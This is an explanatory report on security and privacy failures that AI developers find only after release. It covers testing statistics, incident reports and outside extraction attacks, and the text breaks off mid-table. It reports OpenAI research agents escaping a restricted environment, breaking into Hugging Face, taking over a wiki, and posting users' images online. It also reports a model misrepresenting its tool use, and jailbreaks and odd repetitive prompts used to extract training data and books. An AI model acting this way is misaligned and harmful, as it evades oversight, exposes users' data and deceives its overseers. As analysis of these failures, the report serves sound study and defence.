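# What AI developers learn about the security and privacy of frontier models only after release

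## Why testing before release misses problems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and run them as services, through their own chat applications or through programming interfaces that other firms build on. Such a company is the model's operator. Operators test a model before they release it, often for months and with outside help, but many security and privacy failures are found only when people use the service. These include security failures, in which someone makes the service do what its operator or user has forbidden, and privacy failures, in which personal or confidential information reaches someone with no right to it, though one event is often both.

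### The parts of a model service

An AI model is only one part of the software people use when they talk to an assistant. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's unread mail. The web application, which stores accounts and conversations, checks who the user is and retrieves the conversation so far. It then assembles the text that the model will process, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation and the new request, in that order. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the user does not normally see. A filter may check the request before it reaches the model. Such filters are usually classifiers, which are models that label a text or an account as, for example, harmful or harmless.

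In this case, the model first calls a connected tool, the mail account. The tool returns the messages, and the application adds them to the text. A model that takes a series of actions with tools in this way is called an agent. The model then writes the summary, another filter checks it, and the application displays and stores it. The operator also keeps copies in logs for some period for billing, making repairs and detecting abuse. The whole system depends on suppliers for rented data centres, open-source libraries and analytics software.

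A fault in any part of the system can expose the user. If the application matches a stored conversation to the wrong account, a stranger can see it even if the model works as well as it did in testing. The way the parts connect also matters, because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail as one run of text, separated by little more than markers.

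Developers recognised early that much of the protection would have to come from measures outside the model. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended rate limits, content filtering, approval of applications before they go live and monitoring for unusual activity, and each of these can fail in addition to the model itself.

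### Stages of release, and what operators test

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In research, the model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. In internal deployment, the company's employees use it for practical work. External deployment opens it to people and organisations more broadly, often starting with a small group. GPT-3, for example, started as a private beta in 2020. Limited release means use by a restricted group, whether staff or vetted customers, before or instead of general release.

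Each step increases the number of conversations and the variety of files and tools the model works with. General release also brings in people who want to break the service, few of whom work for the operator.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company relies on targeted evaluations, red teaming and other checks before release. A targeted evaluation is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of bad behaviour, with a procedure for scoring the replies. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail before an adversary does. More than 100 outsiders, who spoke 45 languages between them, red-teamed GPT-4o over several months, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Much of the effort goes into severe dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*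 names areas including cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful manipulation. Testing the model alone would not find a different kind of problem, such as a mix-up of two customers' chat histories.

A newer method tries to replicate ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the bad replies, and after the release the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to measure the forecast's error. They worked with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied misbehaviour by the model, such as deception and forbidden content, rather than break-ins or leaks, but their detailed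 error figures are some of the best available measurements of how much test results differ from real use.

### Rare failures

Suppose that a failure occurs once in a million conversations, and that conversations are independent. The probability that 100,000 test conversations all pass without the failure is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 0.905, so testers have about a 9.5% chance of seeing it at all. If the service handles 100 million conversations after release, its operator should expect the failure 100 times.

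The same arithmetic limits what developers can conclude from a clean result. If the true rate of a failure is p, the probability that n tests all find nothing is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, any rate up to 3/n is still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 100,000 tests find no failures, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

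| Tests run | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once | Highest rate that a clean result leaves open (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

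Evaluations are usually near the top of this table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models.

The rule of three can also make a clean test look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that testers will recognise every failure they see. Williams and colleagues could not assume this when they searched some 700,000 items of real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, since nobody had yet described the failures they were looking for. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, a search that found nothing ruled out only rates above about 2.9 in 100,000, whereas the rule of three alone would have put the limit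 at 0.4 in 100,000.

One response is to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. A model's replies vary, so a query that fails to draw out a forbidden answer on one attempt may succeed on a later one. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance of success, which they call the elicitation probability, for each query in a small test set. They then put the ten highest values on a transformed scale, −log(−log p), on which the riskiest query's score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of the misuse cases. This is a real improvement on waiting for the failure to happen, but a factor of ten is a large error when deciding whether to release a model. The method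 also assumes that queries in testing and in deployment come from the same distribution, and attackers have every reason to use queries that differ from those in the test.

### Adversaries who adapt

The misuse forecasts of Jones and colleagues cover only adversaries who do not adapt. Real adversaries do, which undermines the arithmetic above. A rate such as one in a million describes what happens when conversations arrive more or less at random, but an attacker looks for a conversation in which the model fails and then repeats it. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid) that works in only 1% of attempts. A hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. If the attacker posts the wording on a forum, a failure that was rare in ordinary traffic can become common within a day.

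Attackers also have more time than testers. A red team works for weeks or months, often on an unfinished version of the model. Attackers can use the finished service for as long as it runs and study each fix for hints about what to try next. More testing helps find rare failures, and developers can estimate how much testing that takes. But it helps against adaptive attackers only to the extent that testers anticipate what those attackers will try, and no number of tests guarantees that.

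### Parts that fail only in combination

Connecting more tools to an assistant multiplies the combinations that a tester would have to cover. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, even before counting the different orders in which the assistant could call them. The danger often comes from combining tools that would each do limited harm alone. For example, an assistant that can both open private mail and send data to outside websites could leak the mail, and testing the two tools separately would not reveal this.

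Testing can also miss problems that arise from a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a long-running agent, steps that looked acceptable individually added up to an outcome nobody would have approved.

Testing an agent together with all the systems it uses is difficult because, as Williams and colleagues explain, a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on outside systems or alter them. Running an unreleased model on live systems risks the leaks and damage that the test is meant to predict, and rebuilding those systems exactly is often impossible. The researchers instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%,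 about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could draw on the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only connections. However, the trial used coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, for which the full state of the code was available, and nobody has a comparable record of a customer's mailbox and everything connected to it.

The study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do sums while presenting the action as a web search. The simulation predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 in real traffic, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of their large errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and say changes in what users asked mattered less.

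### Users who behave unlike test prompts

Changes in what users ask matter less when a test consists of real conversations, but most tests do not. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) criticised academic test sets that used multiple-choice questions, left out the context of use or had prompts in a style that real users seldom use. Tests still differ from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each conventional test suite as tests, against 5.4% of those from real traffic. It seems to have recognised the tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This makes test results less reliable, both because the prompts are unrepresentative and because a model may behave better when its input looks like an exam.

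Prompts that once caused trouble in real use are no sure guide either. OpenAI keeps collections of them and reports the scores when it releases a model. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had shifted by at least half between one model and the next, these scores predicted the direction of the shift 7 times, about as well as a coin. Simulation from a representative sample of conversations got 12 right. (Where little had changed it had less to offer: over all 20 categories tracked for GPT-5.4, it did not beat the simple assumption that the previous model's rates would continue.)

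Even a perfect sample of last month's conversations covers only how people used models that month. People find new uses for a more capable model, and a new tool or a news event can change what they ask it to do.

The simulation also leaves a gap in privacy testing that is hard to close, because it used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other firms' applications and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. Contracts, medical letters and customer lists are likely to be most common in this excluded traffic, so an operator that respects its users' choices will know least about the conversations in which a leak would do the most harm. Outside evaluators know even less because, as OpenAI concedes, they generally cannot see real conversations.

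### What "not anticipated" can mean

Operators conclude that they can learn things from a model's use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. How far this justifies an early release is disputed. The reasons above do not settle the dispute, because they would apply equally to a model that its operator had held back for another year.

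The claim that nobody anticipated a problem is also easy to apply too broadly, because people make it in at least three different situations. The division below is a working one for sorting cases and does not come from the literature.

A problem is unforeseen if nobody inside or outside the company had described it before it appeared. Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, seems to have been unforeseen, so people did learn something new from the model's use. But an unforeseen problem can still be foreseeable, and Williams and colleagues later found that their simulation would have exposed this habit before release.

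A problem is misjudged when people foresee it but are wrong about its form or frequency. In its 2022 review of misuse, OpenAI admitted that some cases it had expected were more common than it had anticipated. By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking had also become a misjudged problem, because the researchers knew what to look for but still greatly underestimated its rate. In such cases, developers can measure the problem once the model is in use.

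A problem is known but unrepaired if someone had already published it, perhaps as an attack on a research system, but the operator left it in place until somebody demonstrated it in a product. The operator learns little about such a flaw from the product's use, which may show how much damage the flaw does or simply make it embarrassing enough to fix. Treating the flaw as something that could have been learned only after release would give the operator too much credit.

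The main way to tell these apart is by comparing the dates when the first public description appeared, when the product shipped, and when the repair came. But operators do not publish all their internal risk assessments, so when a problem looks unforeseen from outside, someone at the operator may have known about it for months.

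## Incident reports: user data exposed by the software around the model

Some of the dates for such a comparison appear in incident reports, which operators publish after something goes wrong. The best reports include the chain of causes, the number of people affected, who noticed the problem, how long the public waited to hear about it and what the operator fixed. Few include all of this, as four exposures of user data between 2023 and 2026 show. The model did nothing unusual in three of them, while in the fourth OpenAI's own agents sent the data out.

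### One user's data in another user's reply

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The cause lay in how ChatGPT stored user information for quick access. It kept a copy in a cache, a temporary store that was faster than looking up each user in the main database for every request. The cache ran on a program called Redis, which ChatGPT accessed through an open-source library called redis-py. The library kept a shared pool of connections and reused them for successive requests.

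According to OpenAI's technical account of the outage, a request on one of these connections joined an incoming queue, and the reply came back through an outgoing queue. The requester collected the reply and then returned the connection to the pool. Suppose Anna opens her account page, and the server cancels her request after it has joined the incoming queue but before the reply is collected. Her reply stays in the connection. If Ben's request then uses the same connection, it receives Anna's reply instead of his own.

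Usually this produced only an error message, because Ben's request expected a different type of data. But if the types matched, the server accepted Anna's data as valid and showed it to Ben. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave each connection a small chance of returning the wrong data.

Invented figures illustrate why a test could miss this. Suppose one request in a million leaves a reply behind, and the types match in one such case in a hundred. A wrong reply then occurs once in 100 million requests. A test of a million requests has about a 1% chance of producing one, while a service that handles a billion requests would produce about ten on average. If cancellations became a hundred times as common, it would produce about a thousand. Red teaming the model would not have improved the testers' chance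 of finding the error, because the model had no part in it.

While investigating, OpenAI discovered a more serious exposure. Some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could have seen another subscriber's name, e-mail address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number, but not the full number. The bug sent some subscription confirmation e-mails, which included the last four digits, to the wrong people. The subscription page could also display another subscriber's details.

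OpenAI said that the details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that day may have been visible to someone else. It believed that the number whose details were actually seen was "extremely low", but it published neither that number nor the number of subscribers in the 1.2%. It also said that the same thing might have happened before 20 March, although it had confirmed no such case.

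OpenAI shut the service down after reports of the bug, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage*. This suggests that users noticed the bug before the company's monitoring detected it. The company announced the exposure of payment details on 24 March, only four days after the outage, according to ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information*.

OpenAI sent the maintainers of redis-py a patch and contacted the subscribers whose details might have leaked. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This check is probably more valuable than the patch, because it should catch mix-ups from any cause. The company also improved its logging to detect these mix-ups, which suggests that it could not reliably detect them before. Nothing in its account indicates that anyone had described this bug beforehand, so it was probably unforeseen,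 although mixing up customers' data is a familiar risk in any service that stores it together.

### Shared conversations in search results

In mid-2025, private conversations became easy to find without any bug of this kind. ChatGPT let users share a conversation through a link to a web page. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Google indexed these shared conversations, so strangers could find them with an ordinary search, and that OpenAI then switched the feature off. Shared conversations from xAI's assistant Grok also appeared in search engines that summer.

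Each step worked normally. The user pressed a button to share a conversation, the application put it on a public page, and a search engine indexed the page. But someone who shares a chat with a colleague may not expect a stranger to find it by searching for a phrase in it. This was a foreseeable design error, since search engines have indexed public pages for decades and website owners can ask them to leave a page out.

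Designers may have misjudged how people would understand the sharing screen and what they would share. A warning on that screen helps only if people read and understand it. An operator could learn a lot about this before release by watching volunteers use the feature.

Switching the feature off is also only a partial repair. It prevents new pages from appearing in search results, but it cannot recall copies that other people have already saved. The operator can count the conversations that its users shared, but it cannot easily count the strangers who read them. (Shared links caused trouble again in October 2026, through a flaw that the next section describes.)

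### A breach at a supplier

In November 2025 an attacker obtained data about OpenAI's customers through its analytics supplier, Mixpanel, without entering OpenAI's systems. OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how visitors used platform.openai.com, its website for customers who build on its API. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the breach started with a fraudulent text message. The attacker then exported a dataset from Mixpanel.

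The dataset could include a customer's name, e-mail address, approximate location, browser, operating system, referring websites and account identifiers. It contained no conversations, passwords or payment details, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The main danger was phishing, since a thief could use the data to impersonate OpenAI convincingly in a message. The company did not say how many people the breach affected.

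Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day, 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the intrusion. Customers had no warning during those 17 days, when a phishing message would have been most likely to fool them.

OpenAI emphasised that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". The attacker did get in through Mixpanel, but OpenAI had chosen to use a supplier that would hold its customers' names and addresses. Website analytics can often use random identifiers instead, which would have been much less useful to a thief. Mixpanel was also an attractive target because it had, by its own count, more than 11,000 corporate customers.

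OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, expanded its security reviews of other suppliers and raised its requirements for them. It also corrected its public notice about the breach. OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* preserves part of the original notice, which said that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users. On 19 December OpenAI added that it had affected a limited number of them, those who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI says that it had identified and notified these people along with everyone else affected. If so, OpenAI knew from the start which users were affected, but its public notice was wrong for 23 days.

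### Agents that posted users' images

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then began reviewing what its agents had done in earlier research and test runs, working backwards month by month. It publishes the results in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and on 25 September it added a finding about user data.

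Agents in OpenAI's research environment sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The vast majority of this data did not come from users, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). But PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it also found "53 instances to date where user-provided images were posted to image-hosting sites". The links were unlisted, meaning the sites did not advertise them.

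Users had uploaded the leaked images to ChatGPT, with account settings that allowed OpenAI to train models on them. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the account details and used a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that looks for personal information, to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. The images then became part of the data that agents used in research, and some of those agents uploaded them to image-hosting sites.

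These agents were running in OpenAI's research environment, not in the service that the users had signed up for. Staged release does not prevent an unfinished model from reaching user data, so a model that nobody outside the company can use may still expose the data of customers who use a model already on sale.

#### Consent and the filter

News reports differ on whether these users had agreed to have their data used for training. *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (Infostart, 2026), a Hungarian report, describes them as having consented, whereas *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) says they had not opted out. The second, weaker description fits how the setting works, because users have to turn off "Improve the model for everyone" to keep their conversations out of training.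 Someone who never opened the settings page would therefore count as having allowed it. In either case, permission to train on an image does not cover publishing it, and OpenAI called the uploads "not an appropriate use of this data".

The filter offered limited protection. Removing the link to an account makes it harder to look up who owns an image, but the image may still show a face, a house number or a medical letter. OpenAI would not say whether any of the images showed real people. Constantin reports that three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that personal details can remain in the anonymised data. According to The Insider's article on the contractors who review ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI has acknowledged that the Privacy Filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references to private information.

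Removing account details also affected OpenAI's ability to notify people. In 2023 it could write to the subscribers whose payment details had leaked, but in 2026 it said that it could not notify the owners of the images, because its technical approach and its privacy policy prevented it from "reassociating" images with accounts. This is a real trade-off, because a record linking each training image to its owner would make notification possible but could itself be stolen. Owners who do not know that a picture is online cannot ask for it to be taken down.

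#### What the number 53 counts

OpenAI reported 53 "instances", which many headlines turned into 53 images. Infostart points out that OpenAI did not say whether this means exactly 53 images or 53 operations, each of which could have uploaded several. The number of people affected could be lower than 53, because one person may have supplied several images, or higher, if some operations uploaded more than one image. If OpenAI cannot link the images to accounts, it probably cannot count the people either. PetaPixel reports that OpenAI also declined to explain how it had determined that the images came from users, so outsiders cannot check the number.

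The delay before disclosure is also uncertain, because OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images. It said only that they were posted before it introduced new safeguards after the Hugging Face breach. The images may have been online for weeks or many months before anyone at the company noticed.

By the time of the announcement, the hosting providers had removed most of the images at OpenAI's request, but some were still online. OpenAI said that, to prevent further leaks, it had secured and red-teamed its systems against attempts to send data out, added monitoring and started to build safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to run. It has not yet published results for these measures.

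#### In what sense it was a first

Mills calls the image leak the first publicly known example of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem* makes a similar claim about OpenAI's "agent problem". Both claims are only about agents. ChatGPT had already exposed user data in 2023, when it showed people each other's chat titles and payment details, but no agent was involved.

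### Which failures needed a model

An ordinary software failure, unlike a model failure, would still happen if the model were replaced with a program that gives the same fixed answer to every question. With such a program, Redis would still have returned Anna's data to Ben, Google would still have indexed the shared pages, and the attacker would still have copied Mixpanel's dataset. Only the image leak would not have happened, because the program would not have uploaded a file.

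The image leak also depended on ordinary engineering decisions. OpenAI put users' images in an environment where agents could read them, and that environment could connect to outside websites. If either had been missing, the agents could not have published the images. This is encouraging, because engineers know how to restrict access to data and block outgoing connections, while nobody can yet guarantee how an agent will behave.

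The agents' involvement makes the repair harder to verify. In 2023 OpenAI could describe the exact sequence of events that caused the leak, fix it and test the fix. An agent can reach the same result by many routes, so blocking one image-hosting site may only lead it to use another. An agent can also leak data without an attacker. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* contrasts the image leak with a conventional hack because the agents moved the images while carrying out their tasks.

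Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the AI research group Transluce, told Mills that when a business gives an agent access to sensitive information, the agent could plausibly take an action that reveals some of it. The concern is reasonable, but the 53 cases don't show how often this happens, because they occurred in OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI excludes business accounts from its training data unless an administrator opts in.

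### How far to trust an operator's account

An operator can usually explain the cause of an incident better than anyone else because it has the logs and the code, but its explanation deserves more confidence when others can check it. The 2023 bug was in an open-source library, so programmers outside OpenAI could examine the bug and the fix. Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's research environment, so the account of the image leak rests mostly on the company's word. Still, an admission that goes beyond what outsiders had noticed is fairly good evidence, and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing the exposure of payment details in 2023 or the 53 cases in 2026.

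Incident reports are much weaker evidence of how often user data is exposed, because the public sees only the incidents that a company discovers and decides to publish. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 that a hacker had gained access to its internal messaging systems, but the public learned of this only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it (Fortune, 2024). The hacker obtained details about the company's technology and is not known to have obtained user data, but the case shows that a serious break-in can stay hidden from the public for more than a year.

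How a company classifies a problem also affects what it publishes about it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company explained that "historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment here means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. OpenAI used to discuss such behaviour in research publications, including the system cards that accompany its models, and has since introduced a framework for disclosing it as incidents. Part of any rise in reported incidents during 2026 may therefore come from this change in policy.

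The number of incidents in a continuing review is also hard to interpret. By mid-September 2026 OpenAI had identified about two dozen cases of undesirable behaviour by agents, according to a person cited by Reuters, and the number kept rising as its teams worked through the logs. The count depends on how much of the logs the teams have read as well as on how often agents misbehave, so outsiders would need to know how many runs had been examined to work out a rate. Two dozen incidents would be far more alarming in a thousand runs than in ten million.

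Comparing companies is even harder. The four cases do not show that OpenAI protects data worse than its competitors, although it appears in all of them. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even a low rate of failure would produce many incidents, and a company that publishes detailed reports will look worse than one that publishes none. Legal duties to report, covered in a later section, could reduce the distortion caused by uneven reporting, but only for incidents that a company has noticed.

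Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer does. In July 2024 an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as plain text, so a hacker with access to the computer could read them. Fortune reports that OpenAI then released a version that encrypted them. Because the files were on the user's own computer, Pereira Vieito could find the problem without OpenAI's logs.

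## Outside tests: extracting training data, model details and conversations

Pereira Vieito could examine the files on his own computer, but most outsiders who test an AI service have only an ordinary account and a budget for queries. They cannot see the operator's logs or training data, so they look for leaks in the content and timing of replies or in the size of network messages. Since 2023, researchers working this way have recovered training data, the dimensions of a hidden layer, the topics of encrypted chats, and private conversations from test accounts.

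### Memorised text and how to recognise it

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. It mostly learns patterns that many texts share, but it can also retain particular passages and reproduce them word for word, which is called memorisation. This is a privacy problem when a passage contains personal information, such as someone's phone number.

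Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish two ways of measuring memorisation. A memorised passage is discoverable if the model completes it when given the words that come before it in the training data, so the tester needs a copy of that data. It is extractable if someone without the data can find any prompt that makes the model produce it. Attackers care about extraction, but it is harder to measure because the tester has to recognise training data among pages of ordinary output. Researchers who attacked the older model GPT-2 in 2021 searched Google by hand for suspicious passages and confirmed that about 600 were training data.

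Nasr and colleagues automated the search by collecting nine terabytes of public text of the kind that developers train on and indexing it so that they could quickly look up any string. They counted a hit when the model's output shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this collection. To choose that threshold, they checked news articles newer than the training sets and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, so a 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the method misses any memorised passage that is not in the collection, so its counts are lower bounds.

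Estimates of how much training data a model can reproduce may be far too low if they are based on sampling its output. Researchers had a list of passages that GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, could complete. When the model was prompted with random scraps of Wikipedia, several hundred billion tokens of its output contained only about 35% of those passages.

### Why chat training hid memorisation

The same researchers sent random scraps of text to gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model they tested as ChatGPT, and it seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Of the 50 million tokens it wrote, 0.02% belonged to copied passages. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable OpenAI model without the chat format, the figure was 0.85%, about 40 times as high.

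One reason was the format. A chat model begins its reply after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a user cannot simply have it continue a half-finished sentence. The other was that developers train chat models to answer helpfully and to decline some requests. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage about the BBC that it had memorised, it replied that they had not given it complete information about the number of staff. The format and this training change how the model responds to ordinary prompts, but they do not delete the passage from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A test that uses only ordinary prompts therefore cannot distinguish a model that no longer stores a passage from one that stores it but does not output it in response to those prompts.

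The researchers then found an odd, repetitive request that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and write text resembling a raw web page. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was training data, which appeared 150 times as often as with ordinary prompts. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. The output included personal details of dozens of people, including an e-mail signature with its owner's contact details.

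The researchers probably found only a small part of the training data that could be extracted. For the open models, they used the Good-Turing estimator, which estimates the probability that the next find will be new as the share of finds so far that have appeared exactly once. If 80 of 100 finds have appeared once, that probability is about 0.8. Over 93% of the strings from ChatGPT had appeared only once, and the researchers estimated that a larger budget would yield more than ten times as much data.

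The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Several other people had noticed the model's strange behaviour in early August without realising that it was outputting training data. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried. Blocking the request would have stopped this attack, but the memorised text would have stayed in the weights.

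The problem was already known. The GPT-2 attack was two years old, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests related to extracting training data. Outsiders added evidence that chat training had hidden the memorisation without removing it.

### Newer models and whole books

That lesson has held for later models. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, developed two attacks that undo the chat training and recovered thousands of training examples. Customers can cause the same effect without hostile intent when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose. Given only a description of the plot, they reproduced passages from books, including books by authors whose work was not in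 the fine-tuning examples.

In the most detailed recent test of live services, *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen well-known books from four models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They also ran the procedure on one newly published novel as a control. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked for the rest of the passage. If the reply matched closely enough, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak that tries randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds.

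Scoring was deliberately strict. A program found the runs of words that the reply and the book had in common, joined runs separated by only a few words, and threw away anything that was still shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matched words that remained divided by the length of the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
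|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row of the table is a single run, with settings the researchers tuned for that model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorise. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, but it sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text.

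Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less of the book, and for one of the thirteen books, extraction failed at the opening request on every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of them still in copyright in the United States. The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after developers had finished collecting data for all four models. No model could continue it, which is good evidence that the long matches were memorized.

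Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, although the researchers do not claim their report was the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

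These results matter more for copyright than for privacy. Models are much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data, and a famous novel has far more copies online than a private letter. The extracted books show that the safeguards can fail for very long passages, but the personal details that Nasr and colleagues recovered in 2023 are more direct evidence of a risk to individuals.

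*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat text a user puts in the prompt, whether or not it was trained on that text. A tester who tried this only on training data would see a high success rate and could mistake it for extraction. Testers can avoid this mistake by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as the new novel in the books experiment.

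Invented text causes the opposite confusion because it can look like leaked data. If ChatGPT shows a user what looks like a stranger's medical record, the text could be a memorised page, another customer's live conversation or fiction, and the user usually can't check which. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". He had reported an apparent leak between ChatGPT users through OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. By his account, OpenAI at first misjudged the report, then reopened it, gave it top priority and paid him $2,000. The bounty page lists the flaw as accepted and fixed, which is better evidence of a real leak than the output alone.

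### Working out a model's dimensions from its scores

Other researchers tried to extract details of the model itself. Operators treat a frontier model's weights and internal design as trade secrets, and OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* invites reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information. But Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that a service's ordinary answers can reveal part of the design.

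To choose its next token, a model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Its last layer, a matrix W, turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary: z = Wh. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h has only a few thousand entries, a number called the width of the last layer. Because the scores are computed from h, they cannot contain more independent information than h does.

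A toy model shows how the width leaks. Let the vocabulary have four words and the hidden vector two entries, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three different prompts might then give these scores:

| Hidden vector, which the customer cannot see | "cat" | "dog" | "sat" | "ran" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
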